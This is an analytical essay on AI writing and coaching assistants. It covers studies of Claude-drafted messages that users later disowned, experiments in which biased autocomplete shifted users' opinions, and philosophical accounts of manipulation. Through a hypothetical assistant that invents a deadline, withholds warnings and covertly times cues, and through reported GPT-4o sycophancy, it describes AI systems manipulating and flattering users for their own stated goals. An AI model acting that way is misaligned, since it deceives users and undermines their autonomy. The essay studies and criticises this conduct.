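Signs of actual action distortion appeared in 0.018% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.016% to 0.021%), or roughly 270 of the 1.5 million. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, mostly to romantic interests, relatives and former partners, and then came back to say they regretted it. The summary of this group includes remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", but a model wrote these to illustrate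 what users said, so they are not exact quotations.

The researchers give the example of a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At the same rate, about 18,000 of them would contain this kind of regret.

These users had read and approved their messages, and nobody had hidden anything from them, yet they later said "It wasn't me" and could no longer endorse what they had sent. Their regret may combine two complaints, that the message didn't sound like them and that it didn't work. Many of these messages led to rejection, blocking or a worse quarrel. Someone whose AI-written message led to a second date has little reason to come back and disown it, even if it was just as unlike them.

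The 0.018% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people send words that aren't really theirs. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could detect regret only if the user expressed it to Claude in the same conversation. They would miss someone who sent the message, regretted it and told only a friend, or someone who never noticed that the message misrepresented them. The researchers consider their estimate a likely lower bound, which seems reasonable, although with an event this rare, even a low rate of false positives from the rating model could inflate the count. Transcripts also don't show what happened outside the conversation. A user who writes "perfect, I'll send this" may still have rewritten the message or decided not to send it.

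A separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down showed a similar gap between initial approval and what came later. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions were rated thumbs-up more often than average. Those with signs of actual action distortion were rated thumbs-up much less often. The second result is partly built in, because regret was one of the signs and people tend not to praise what they regret. The first result is more informative. People liked getting the script, and they could rate it before the recipient had answered.

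A rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated an assistant that asked what they wanted to say. Still, ratings like these can feed into training, so the result matters for how companies build assistants. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which is a program that scores responses so that training can favour the ones people would prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over, sampled 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the preference model to select among them. The selected responses took over about as often as the full set did. The preference model therefore neither encouraged nor discouraged the assistant from scripting people's lives, whereas raw thumbs-up ratings might encourage it.

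Over the year to the end of 2025, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, with a sharp increase around June. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. In the main sample, about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, and both potential distortion and signs of actual distortion became more common as vulnerability increased. The people most likely to hand over a difficult message may have the least energy to check whether it sounds like them.

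### When the suggestion changes the writer's mind

Endorsement works as a test only if the user's considered view is independent of the suggestion. Several experiments suggest that it often isn't.

In the earliest of them, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. For others, an assistant built on the language model GPT-3 suggested how to continue, and the researchers had instructed it to argue for one side. More than 1,500 people took part, and those with an assistant were about twice as likely to write in agreement with it, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Their answers to a survey afterward also leaned toward the assistant's opinion, though most hadn't noticed that it had one. Mor Naaman,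 one of the researchers, described how co-writing feels: "I'm expressing my own thoughts with some aid."

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and others then ran two more large experiments, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words that favoured the tests. Another read a list of the AI's arguments before writing but had no autocomplete, and a control group had neither. The autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group on a five-point scale.

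The list of arguments shifted people's views less than the autocomplete did. This matters for ownership because a writer who changes her mind after reading a good argument has simply learned something. If the arguments alone had produced the whole shift, the list should have worked about as well. Something about writing with the suggestions seems to have added to the arguments' effect, though people may also have skimmed the list and read the suggestions more carefully.

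The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested text and so wrote every word themselves. These participants chose to refuse the suggestions, so comparing them with the control group is less reliable than comparing the randomly assigned groups.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with a biased assistant shifted from their earlier position toward the assistant's, while the control group's opinions didn't change. Most of those exposed to the bias called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

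The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterward, but neither warning reduced the shift in opinions. Williams-Ceci had expected the advance warning to work because similar warnings have reduced the effect of misinformation. The experiments don't show whether the shift lasts beyond the session or why it happened. According to Dolan, people may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had just written, inferred their opinions from it, or had the AI's points fresher in mind.

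Naaman calls the effect "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, although whether it is manipulation depends on how the term is defined. The assistants in these studies were biased on purpose. Naaman told reporters that built-in bias is "a very plausible scenario", according to Scientific American. An assistant like Ruth's is biased toward particular replies from her rather than toward a position on fracking.

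### How an idea gets in

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) returned to the social media task to study what happens while people write. They had 19 people write with an opinionated assistant, then immediately showed each writer a recording of the session and asked what they had been thinking at each point.

Usually, the writer paused to think, and within a second or two a suggestion appeared at the cursor. The writer turned to reading it. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one participant said. Writers then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion, and many accepted anything that didn't contradict their views. Last, they made it personal by trimming it, changing words or adding an example from their own life, usually while keeping its main idea. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing, in which writers judge whether they agree with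 a suggestion instead of working out what they think.

One participant had planned to write mostly about the good side of social media. The assistant kept suggesting fake news, harassment and mental health, and the participant accepted these because they "weren't wrong". Another noticed that the text had moved away from their original neutral stance but was comfortable with this because they could always change it back. Rejecting a suggestion didn't always remove its influence. Two participants who disliked the suggestions began arguing against them, and so still wrote about the subject the assistant had raised.

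To see how common this was, the researchers analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and sorted both the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics. Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner, which suggests they spent much of the saved time reading suggestions. For each suggestion a writer saw on a topic, the essay contained 4.4 more words about it, including 1.95 that the writer had typed themselves. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic roughly quadrupled the odds that the topic appeared in the essay (odds ratio 3.97) and raised the odds that the writer typed something about it themselves (odds ratio 1.65).

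These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence, because the assistant based its suggestions on what the writer had already typed. A person who had started writing about loneliness would tend to get suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the groups avoids most of this problem, because the assistants were assigned at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the positive one wrote more about global connections. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people writing alone.

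The participants' sense of control was partly accurate, because they could refuse any sentence. But they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant showed them, and much of the influence seems to have come from those ideas. This may also be why warnings failed. A warning is meant to make people careful about what they accept, and these writers already believed they were being careful.

The composition test now looks less reassuring for Ruth. She can compose every sentence herself and still be talking about the Leeds contract because the assistant raised it. Asking her afterward whether she endorses the sentence may not settle whose view it is, since the suggestion may have helped form the opinion she uses to judge it. It would be better to compare her answer with what she thought before the meeting, as the second Williams-Ceci experiment did with its participants. But that would make every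 change of mind suspect, including the good ones.

### A speech aid trained on one person's words

Composing every word is hard work for some people. Tobias Weinberg, a researcher at Cornell Tech, has had a speech impairment since his teens and talks by typing on his phone and showing people the screen. People who use such aids typically communicate at 12 to 18 words a minute, compared with 125 to 185 for ordinary speech. Under a strict composition test, if they used an assistant to converse faster, the words would no longer count as their own.

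*I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when Weinberg trained an assistant on his own messages. From November 2024 to May 2025 he recorded his side of his face-to-face conversations, a total of 19,764 messages. The team used them to fine-tune a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to finish his sentences as he would. He then used it every day from June to August 2025 and kept a diary. Suggestions appeared as grey text after his cursor, and he could accept any number of words, starting from the first.

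He accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages, most often a single word. In 114 of the 153, he accepted everything offered. He rated his control over his "voice" at 3.94 out of 5 on average. Messages with accepted suggestions averaged 41.7 words a minute, against 31.4 for the others, but the speeds varied so widely that the gain is uncertain.

At its best, the assistant let him say more. In a message explaining his research to a Venezuelan acquaintance in a mixture of Spanish and English, he typed 8 of the 25 words and accepted the rest. The message described his research accurately, in the way he naturally talks. At an empanada shop, the assistant offered *doradito*, a word young Argentines use for nicely browned crust. He would have used the same word, though it wasn't in his training data. When he was describing a study, the assistant added that the researcher had "later analyzed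 the themes in the responses". He hadn't planned to say this, but he kept it because it was true and useful.

That last case closely resembles the co-writing experiments, since a suggestion added an idea the writer hadn't planned to include. It seems much less troubling, though, because Weinberg knew the subject well enough to check the addition at a glance, and the assistant wasn't promoting an opinion. His approval counted in part the way a minister's approval of a speech does.

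In other settings the assistant got in the way or steered him. While he was helping a friend fix code, its suggestions were irrelevant or wrong in 66 of 68 messages. In conversations that jumped between research and everyday topics, most of its suggestions led toward things he hadn't meant to bring up. It also raised his religious background when he was introducing himself to someone in an academic setting. Over the three months, he noticed it pulling conversations toward familiar patterns and vocabulary, "narrowing my expression rather than expanding it". This narrowing is a small-scale version of Lang's worry about dropping anchor. The team had instructed the model not to introduce new ideas or unfamiliar phrasing, and a model that continues a person's past sentences may well hold them to old habits.

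The assistant also learned from a record that made Weinberg seem more polite than his friends knew him to be. Within two weeks of starting to record himself, he was swearing less and leaving out gossip and dark jokes, partly because he didn't want the model to learn them. He went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. The team later removed another 269 messages with an automatic filter for offensive language. Weinberg was content with this because he wanted to decide for himself when to be rude.

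This evidence comes from one person, who also helped to build the system and could change it when it annoyed him. Few users will have either advantage. Still, the study suggests that sounding like the user isn't enough to make words theirs. Earlier research that Weinberg and colleagues cite also found that people often don't feel they own text that an AI wrote for them, even though they put their names to it. Personalising the AI didn't fix this, but giving people more influence over the text did.

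Other people also had trouble telling whose words they were reading. Weinberg's friends usually read his screen as he types, so they saw suggestions before he had accepted or rejected them, and sometimes mistook the suggestions for his own words. One friend told him that since he got the new app, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." About 98% of his messages contained no accepted suggestion from the model, but the friend could not tell which ones.

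## When help toward the user's own goals is manipulation

Ruth had told her assistant to help her get a raise, and she asked for one after it said "Last chance" in her ear. No sponsor had paid for the cue, and she chose her own words. Many people would still say the assistant manipulated her. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and cases like hers count as manipulation under some of their main accounts but not others.

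### Three accounts of manipulation

*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans and has failed to convince her with reasons. Irving could charm her, nag her, exaggerate the drawbacks of her plan, make her feel guilty about it, or find something in it that she fears and heighten that fear. All of these could count as manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

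One answer is that an influence is manipulation when it is hidden from its target. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". An influence is hidden if the target isn't conscious of it, or if it keeps the target from becoming conscious of it by "undermining usually reliable assumptions". Somebody must also intend to hide it. An influence can be open even if people don't understand all the psychology involved. Smokers, for example, know roughly why there is a frightening picture on a cigarette packet. But if they learned that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to put it there to turn smokers into drinkers, they would rightly feel manipulated.

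Susser and colleagues give two examples about drinking. In one, you love martinis but shouldn't drink, and your friends put the finest ones in front of you. You know what they are doing, so if you drink, the decision is yours. In the other, you plan an evening of drinking that you agree is a bad idea, and your friends know that you worry about your weight. They post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will probably see them, without telling you why, and you decide not to drink. Only the second group of friends has manipulated you, even though they got you to do what you thought best.

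Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, collects several counterexamples in which the influence is open. A father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. An employee competing for a promotion openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink again. Susser and colleagues reply that such tactics coerce a target who can't resist them, while a target who can resist but doesn't has simply acted on bad reasons. Klenk objects that, on this view, an influence stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. Whether someone manipulates you would then depend on how alert you are, and the natural remedy would be to train victims to be more alert.

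Susser and colleagues also assume that people who know about an influence can weigh it like any other consideration. The co-writing experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues cast some doubt on this, since warning people that the assistant was biased didn't reduce its effect on their opinions. Susser and colleagues could answer that most of those writers denied that the assistant had influenced them, so the influence was still hidden from them. If that is right, a provider can't stop an influence from being hidden just by announcing it.

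Noggle's own account concerns the state of mind the target ends up in. In 1996 he wrote that beliefs, desires and emotions have norms, and defined manipulation as "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these norms". A belief violates its norm if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if the person dwells on something that matters less to the choice. The norms are the influencer's own, so a person who passes on a panic they share isn't manipulating anyone. Janice's father is a problem for this account too, because he sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty.

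Pressure is a bigger problem. In an example from Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Mark, a horrible cook, tells his wife, Carola, to eat the lunch he made or he will hurt himself. If he means it, her belief is true and her alarm is appropriate, yet this is a clear case of manipulation. In 2025 Noggle widened his account to cover such cases. He now holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or an akratic choice, one that goes against the target's better judgment. This covers people who give in to nagging while thinking that they shouldn't. It is less clear what mistake Carola makes if she sensibly decides that eating a bad lunch is better than letting Mark hurt himself.

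Klenk looks instead at how the influencer picks a method. On the 2021 definition, M acts manipulatively toward S if and only if

- M wants S to do, think or feel something, and uses some method to bring this about; and
- M disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons S may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk calls this careless influence. A manipulator may happen to reveal good reasons, but would have used the same method even if that method revealed no reasons. Mark, Janice's father and the friends with the martinis are all careless in this sense. People can also reveal reasons without arguing, since a picture or a show of emotion can help somebody respond to reasons they really have.

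But Klenk's definition makes almost everyone a manipulator. A job applicant who wears a good suit wants the panel to feel confident, and probably doesn't care whether the suit reveals any reason for confidence. Klenk accepts that the definition covers many sellers, the parents of small children and well-meaning designers who use whatever works. He replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. This is consistent, but it means we can no longer decide whether to object to something just by establishing that it is manipulation.

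### Can an assistant manipulate without meaning to?

The first two accounts were written about human manipulators, who have intentions. Susser and colleagues require an intention to hide the influence, and Noggle's 1996 definition requires an attempt to make somebody fall short of a norm. The choice rule that picked "Last chance" involves neither, since it depends only on expected pay.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several responses. We could drop the requirement of intent, conclude that software can't manipulate, say that it manipulates only in a looser sense, or trace the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it. Susser and colleagues allow something like the last response, because they also discuss manipulative *practices*, strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A provider that builds an assistant to maximise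 raises, and excludes no method, should expect it to frighten some people.

Klenk's definition fits the assistant most easily, because its choice rule ignores whether a cue reveals a reason to Ruth. The cue "Leeds contract" reminds her of a real reason she deserves more money, but if the rule had picked it, it would have been only for its effect on what she says. A meaningless phrase with the same effect would have scored just as well. The same cue could therefore be manipulation from this assistant but honest help from one that considers only cues that give her a reason.

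This matters more over a year of meetings than in a single helpful reminder, where it may seem too fussy. An assistant that doesn't check whether its reasons are good will give Ruth bad ones whenever they work better.

### Persuasion, nudging, deception and coercion

| Influence | How it works | What Ruth's assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offers reasons and evidence that she can examine | Show her, the evening before, what the Leeds contract earned the company |
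| Nudge | Changes how options are presented and leaves them all open | Put her salary target at the top of her meeting notes |
| Deception | Causes a false belief | Say "Last chance" when there is no deadline |
| Coercion | Removes every acceptable alternative | Threaten to send Colin her private complaints about him unless she asks |

Deception is one way of manipulating people, and Susser and colleagues think nearly all deception is manipulative. But a manipulator can also use the truth. In their example, a person arguing with a partner subtly mentions something the partner still feels guilty about, to wear down the partner's resolve.

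Coercion limits people's choices but leaves their thinking intact, and they can usually explain afterward why they gave in. Susser and colleagues write that a coerced person feels used, while a manipulated person feels played.

Nudges are harder to classify. On the hidden-influence account, a nudge is manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. HeartSteps' walking suggestions met neither condition, since users had asked for them and could see what they were for. A surgeon comes closer to manipulation by saying that an operation has a 90% survival rate, knowing that "10% fatality" would put the patient off. Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to state the figure one way or the other, and Ruth's assistant likewise has to choose some words or stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that passengers in a crowded subway car can't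 avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't permit one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

Some writers, including Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, use "persuasion" for every attempt to change a person's mind. Their paper treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens the target's capacity to reason. Its definition of rational persuasion matches the one in the table, so only the labels differ.

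### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from the way the influence works. They argue that manipulation always causes process harm because it fails to respect the target's ability to deliberate. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation changes what the target believes or does in a way that is bad for them. The researchers tested these ideas in experiments with 10,101 people.

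If the false "Last chance" gets Ruth an extra $3,000 a year, she suffers process harm but probably no outcome harm. She could also suffer outcome harm without process harm, if her assistant laid out every reason honestly and she then asked firmly and ruined her relationship with Colin.

Susser and colleagues argue that material loss isn't the main harm of manipulation, so the process can harm even a user who ends up better off. They are replying to the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who thinks online influence should worry us when the influencer's interests diverge from the target's. Ruth's assistant would raise no concern by that standard. In a companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) call the threat to autonomy "deeper" and "more insidious". They borrow an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for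 his own apartment, even though a decorator might do it better, because the choice is supposed to reflect his taste.

Most philosophers don't think process harm is enough to make manipulation wrong overall. They tend to call manipulation *pro tanto* wrong, meaning there is always a reason against it, but other considerations can outweigh that reason. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He seems to have done the right thing, but an honest way of doing it would have been better.

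Ruth's assistant had an honest option, "Leeds contract", which scored only a little lower. To achieve an expected gain of $500 a year, the assistant instead frightened her with a made-up deadline.

### The argument from the user's own goals

A provider could defend the assistant as follows.

1. The assistant pursues Ruth's goals.
2. Ruth chose those goals, and she chose the assistant.
3. Influence that serves goals a person has chosen respects that person.
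4. So the assistant's influence on Ruth isn't manipulation.

The first premise is true of the $58,000, but Ruth also cares how she gets it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced AI assistant as one that acts for its user "in line with the user's expectations". That is a stricter standard than pursuing the user's goal. Ruth expects help with asking for money, but she doesn't expect her assistant to invent deadlines. The provider could fix this by asking her which methods she accepts and building her answers into the goal score. The assistant might then never suggest "last chance". However, most users have probably never thought about which methods they would accept.

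This affects the second premise as well. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a paper about robots, distinguishes settings that a user picks from changes that the robot starts by itself. Choosing a goal and a helper doesn't mean choosing everything the helper does. Ruth picked the salary target, but she didn't pick fear as a method, which the assistant found by predicting how she would react.

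The provider might reply that nobody approves every technique an expert uses. People do hire boxing coaches without discussing how much they will shout, but they know that boxing coaches shout, notice when it happens, and can leave. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan has suggested that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of a particular relationship. People have had a long time to work out those terms with coaches, doctors and friends, but very little time to do so with an AI assistant that speaks in their ear.

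Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. The friends who posted articles about calories were serving your goal, and Irving was serving Tonya's when he kept her away from her partner. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that people who manipulate you toward your own goal don't treat you as free to choose whether and how to pursue it. "I am still imposing my end on you", he writes, and here that end is that you reach your goal.

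There is a good reply to Renzo's objection, but it doesn't fully answer it. The assistant arguably has no ends of its own to impose, and Ruth appointed it, whereas nobody appointed the friends. If anyone is imposing something on Ruth, it is Ruth, who set the target earlier. But on Thursday she was still entitled to decide that the raise wasn't worth an argument, and the assistant made that decision harder by giving her a false reason to hurry.

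The provider could also cite another philosopher, Sarah Buss, in its defence. She argues that manipulation usually leaves people's choices to them, so it doesn't take away their autonomy. Ruth could indeed have said nothing, but a false belief about the deadline made her worse at judging whether to speak, even if her goals and ability to reason were untouched. It seems fair to count that as some loss of autonomy.

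Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if respectful influence is never manipulation. On Klenk's account it can be, as when parents distract a toddler. None of the three accounts mentions whose goal the influence serves. Their tests are whether the influence is hidden, whether it produces a faulty state of mind, and whether the influencer cared about reasons. An assistant can be manipulative by any of these tests while working for its user.

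Under some other definitions, the provider is less likely to count as manipulating the user. The political theorist Robert Goodin counts an influence as manipulation only if it is deceptive and also goes against what the target presumably wants. Anne Barnhill adds to Noggle's 1996 definition the condition that the faulty state is typically or probably not in the target's interest. Ruth wanted the raise and it was good for her, so "Last chance" might not be manipulation under either definition. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as getting people to do something they were "not initially inclined to do". Whether that fits Ruth depends on whether we consider her inclination on Monday or during Colin's silence.

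Susser and colleagues reject any such condition. They think a person can be manipulated into doing what they would have done anyway, because manipulation interferes with how they decide. Ruth's likely reaction supports this view. If she learned that the deadline was false, she could keep the money and still feel that the assistant had tricked her. The shared goal makes the assistant's conduct easier to excuse, but the assistant may still have manipulated her.

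### Hard cases in Colin's office

The false deadline is an easy case, because it deceives Ruth. Small changes to the meeting make the question harder.

**The deadline is real.** Suppose Ruth's mail says that pay decisions for the year close on Friday. "Last chance" is now true, or nearly so, but the assistant still ranks it first because it frightens her. On Noggle's account, whether this is manipulation depends on whether her fear fits the facts. Missing the deadline would cost her a year's extra pay, so some alarm is reasonable. But if the assistant has learned that the word "last" makes her panic far more than that, it is using a true statement to produce an emotion that doesn't fit the situation.

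On the hidden-influence account, Ruth hears the cue but doesn't know why the assistant chose those words. She probably assumes, correctly, that it is telling her about a deadline, but she may not suspect that it tested several phrasings on its model of her and chose the scariest. On Klenk's account, the cue is careless if the assistant would have used it without a deadline, as it did in the original story.

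A fair way to decide whether a cue is manipulative is to compare it with a plainer one, such as "Pay closes Friday". If Ruth gets the plain version and still asks, she is acting because of the deadline. An assistant that chooses a cue that makes her panic over the plain one, because panic works slightly better, is manipulating her, even though it has said nothing false.

**The assistant withholds a warning.** Suppose a colleague's email that morning said Colin had just turned down two other requests and was in a foul mood. The assistant predicts that Ruth would drop the subject if she knew, so it doesn't tell her.

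An assistant can't pass on everything in two or three words, and a good coach wouldn't list an opponent's recent wins to a boxer about to fight. Whether the omission is acceptable depends on what Ruth would do with the information. Leaving it out seems close to tact if it would only make her nervous, but if it would give her a good reason to wait until Monday, the assistant has made that decision for her. If the email instead said that Colin has to cut one job from the team by the end of the month, leaving that out would expose her to a risk she never agreed to take, adding a possible outcome harm.

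All three accounts can cover a deliberate omission, though less neatly than they cover spoken cues. Susser and colleagues would need to count the omission as an influence, which seems right when the assistant chose it for its effect. On Noggle's account, Ruth attends to the wrong things because the assistant has kept a more relevant one from her. The third account applies because the assistant reveals no reasons by staying silent. Lack of time doesn't excuse the omission, because the email arrived in the morning and the meeting was later.

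On Monday Ruth told the assistant, "If I go soft, push me, even if I tell you to stop." On Thursday it says "Ask him" three times through her earbud, and she resents it. The assistant hides nothing from her, so Susser and colleagues wouldn't call this manipulation.

On Noggle's 2025 account, pressure manipulates people by getting them to act against their better judgment. If Ruth still thinks she should ask and is only losing her nerve, the prompts push her toward her judgment and so don't manipulate her. If she has looked at Colin and concluded that this is the wrong day, the same prompts manipulate her because they push her to act against that conclusion. The assistant has to know which is happening, and that is the Anchoring Problem again. On Klenk's account, saying "You asked me to push" would help, since this at least gives her a reason, her own earlier decision.

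**The method works only if the user doesn't know about it.** Suppose the assistant has found that Ruth speaks most firmly when a cue arrives slightly late, just after Colin's silence has begun to unsettle her, so it delays its cues. If it told her, she would wait for the cue and the delay would stop working. The philosopher Alan Strudler counts it as manipulation when a chain of events changes someone's behaviour "only because the person is unaware of that chain". By that standard the delay is manipulation, even though everything the assistant says is true.

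Strudler's standard also covers some innocent conduct. A friend who chats about football to take your mind off an injection may fail if she announces what she is doing. It helps to ask why disclosure would ruin the method. Knowing about it may stop it from working, as with the football. Secrecy is much worse when people would simply refuse if they knew, because it is then a way of avoiding their answer.

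In January, the assistant could tell Ruth that it sometimes times its cues to catch her before she hedges, and ask whether she minds. It could do this without announcing each use. If she agrees, she knows roughly how it influences her, as smokers know roughly how the pictures on cigarette packets influence them. If the provider would rather not ask, it probably expects her to say no.

### Consent given in advance

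In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Philosophers call this self-binding. Ruth's instruction on Monday is a mild version, and many people would want something similar from an assistant.

Odysseus's crew were justified in ignoring his pleas for reasons that don't always apply to an AI assistant in an earbud. He had agreed to be tied up, not just to the goal of surviving. He had predicted exactly what he would say and why, and the song gave him no new information about whether the rocks were dangerous. Releasing him would have killed him, while the ropes caused him some discomfort and came off once the ship had passed.

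Ruth's instruction covers the method, because she asked the assistant to push. It wouldn't cover false deadlines or withheld warnings, which she never mentioned. She also predicted the kind of objection she would make, so if she softens merely because Colin has stopped talking, she is doing what she described on Monday. But if he has just told her that his job is at risk, her objection is not the one she planned for, and her earlier consent is a poor guide to what she would want.

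The assistant often won't be able to tell weakness from a change of mind, and in those cases stopping is the less harmful mistake. If it stops too early, she may lose some money this year, but she can ask again. If it keeps pushing, it may get her into an argument that she has good reason to avoid.

So Ruth should be able to withdraw her consent during the meeting, and nobody should be able to overrule her. The provider has no right to hold her to her earlier consent, and the assistant's prediction that she will be grateful later doesn't justify doing so. Diana's trainer could have made the same prediction about Diana, and the system that converted Bob could have made it about Bob.

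Ruth can cancel the arrangement at any moment, which seems to defeat its purpose, but she can decide in advance what counts as cancelling. She might agree that muttering "leave it" doesn't count, because she always says that, but that taking out the earbud does. The assistant can then ignore the reflex she warned it about and still obey a deliberate decision. For choices that take days, such as whether to send a resignation letter, she could also ask for a delay before a cancellation takes effect, though this makes little sense in a twenty-minute meeting.

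The effect of consent also depends on the account. If Ruth understands the method and agrees to it, the influence is no longer hidden in Susser and colleagues' sense, so it may stop being manipulation. On Noggle's account, a panic that exceeds the facts is still a faulty state of mind, even if she asked for it. On Klenk's, a push that ignores her reasons is still careless. On these last two accounts, her consent can make the manipulation permissible, as it does when people pay a hypnotist to help them stop smoking. The assistant should still prefer "Leeds contract" if it works nearly as well.

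## How an assistant could come to manipulate its user, and how well it works

The choice rule doesn't reward gentleness, which is why "Last chance" beat "Leeds contract". Ruth's nervousness made that result easy to get, but it can also happen with ordinary users.

### The same reply, with more pressure

Suppose an assistant has found a reply that gets people in a certain situation what they want 60% of the time, while the replies they would give by themselves work 40% of the time. If the assistant suggests the reply in neutral wording, 50% of users adopt it, compared with 90% if the wording is pressuring. The rest say what they would have said anyway. These numbers are invented.

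Neutral: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50

Pressuring: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

The recipient hears the same reply in both cases, so the extra eight successes per hundred conversations come entirely from getting more users to say it. If a is the share of users who adopt the suggestion, the expected success rate is 0.4 + 0.2a. Raising adoption by ten percentage points therefore raises success by two percentage points, whether the additional users adopt the reply because they see its merits or because they panic.

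An optimiser, a program that searches for the option with the highest score, will therefore choose pressure. It would do so even if the reply were barely better than the user's own. With success rates of 41% and 40%, pressure would still score higher, at 0.409 against 0.405. This can happen without anyone at the provider intending it, as long as the developers score success and leave some pressuring wordings among the candidates.

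The calculation assumes the reply would work equally well for the people who turn it down, but often it wouldn't, because people have reasons for refusing. Suppose the reply works 80% of the time for the half of users who accept the neutral wording, and their own words work 20% of the time. For the other half, the reply works 40% of the time and their own words 60%. The reply still averages 60% and users' own words 40%, but neutral wording now succeeds 70% of the time and pressure only 62%, because pressure leads people who were right to refuse the reply to accept it.

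An assistant that learned from these outcomes would stop pressuring people, while one that relied on the averages would keep doing it because it would still expect 0.58 from pressure. Better predictions therefore remove only the pressure that fails to serve the goal, so an assistant that knew Ruth better might just get better at frightening her.

### Changing the score

A developer can change what the assistant maximises. Each of these changes removes the preference for pressure in the original example.

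| Change | Neutral | Pressuring | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 0.10 for pressuring wording | 0.50 | 0.48 | Somebody has to define pressure and detect it |
| Score the reply as if every user adopted it | 0.60 | 0.60 | The assistant ignores which wordings a user can actually work with |
| Count only the adoption that plain wording would have won | 0.50 | 0.50 | The assistant has to estimate what each user would have done |
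| Allow only methods that the user has approved | 0.50 | Excluded | Users have to think about methods in advance, and may rule out useful ones |

A penalty deters pressure only if it is larger than the expected gain from pressure. If the suggested reply succeeded 80% of the time, pressure would raise expected success from 0.60 to 0.76, so a penalty of 0.10 would be too small. The penalty also rewards an assistant for finding kinds of pressure that the detector misses.

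Scoring the reply as if everyone adopted it removes any reason to influence the user, including good reasons. Ruth's three cues all aim at the same firm request, so they would score the same, and the assistant would have no reason to prefer "Leeds contract" to "Say fifty-eight", which makes her hedge. Counting only the adoption that plain wording would have produced is more precise, and it resembles the earlier test of comparing "Last chance" with "Pay closes Friday". But in any one meeting the assistant can observe the user's reaction to only one of the two wordings. Both changes also leave a tie, so the developer needs a further rule that the assistant uses plain wording when scores are equal.

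All four changes eliminate the eight extra successes. Some users would rather keep those successes, and a provider that gives them up may lose customers to one that doesn't.

### Training on approval

An assistant can also learn to manipulate its user without computing anything like the choice rule. Companies adjust language models through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce responses that score highly. If the scores come from users' ratings, the model learns to produce whatever users rate highly. Users can rate a suggestion before they know how it turned out, as with the scripts that Claude wrote, so their ratings tend to measure their momentary preference more than their stated goal.

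On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's model, that made it overly agreeable. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal, according to a company statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

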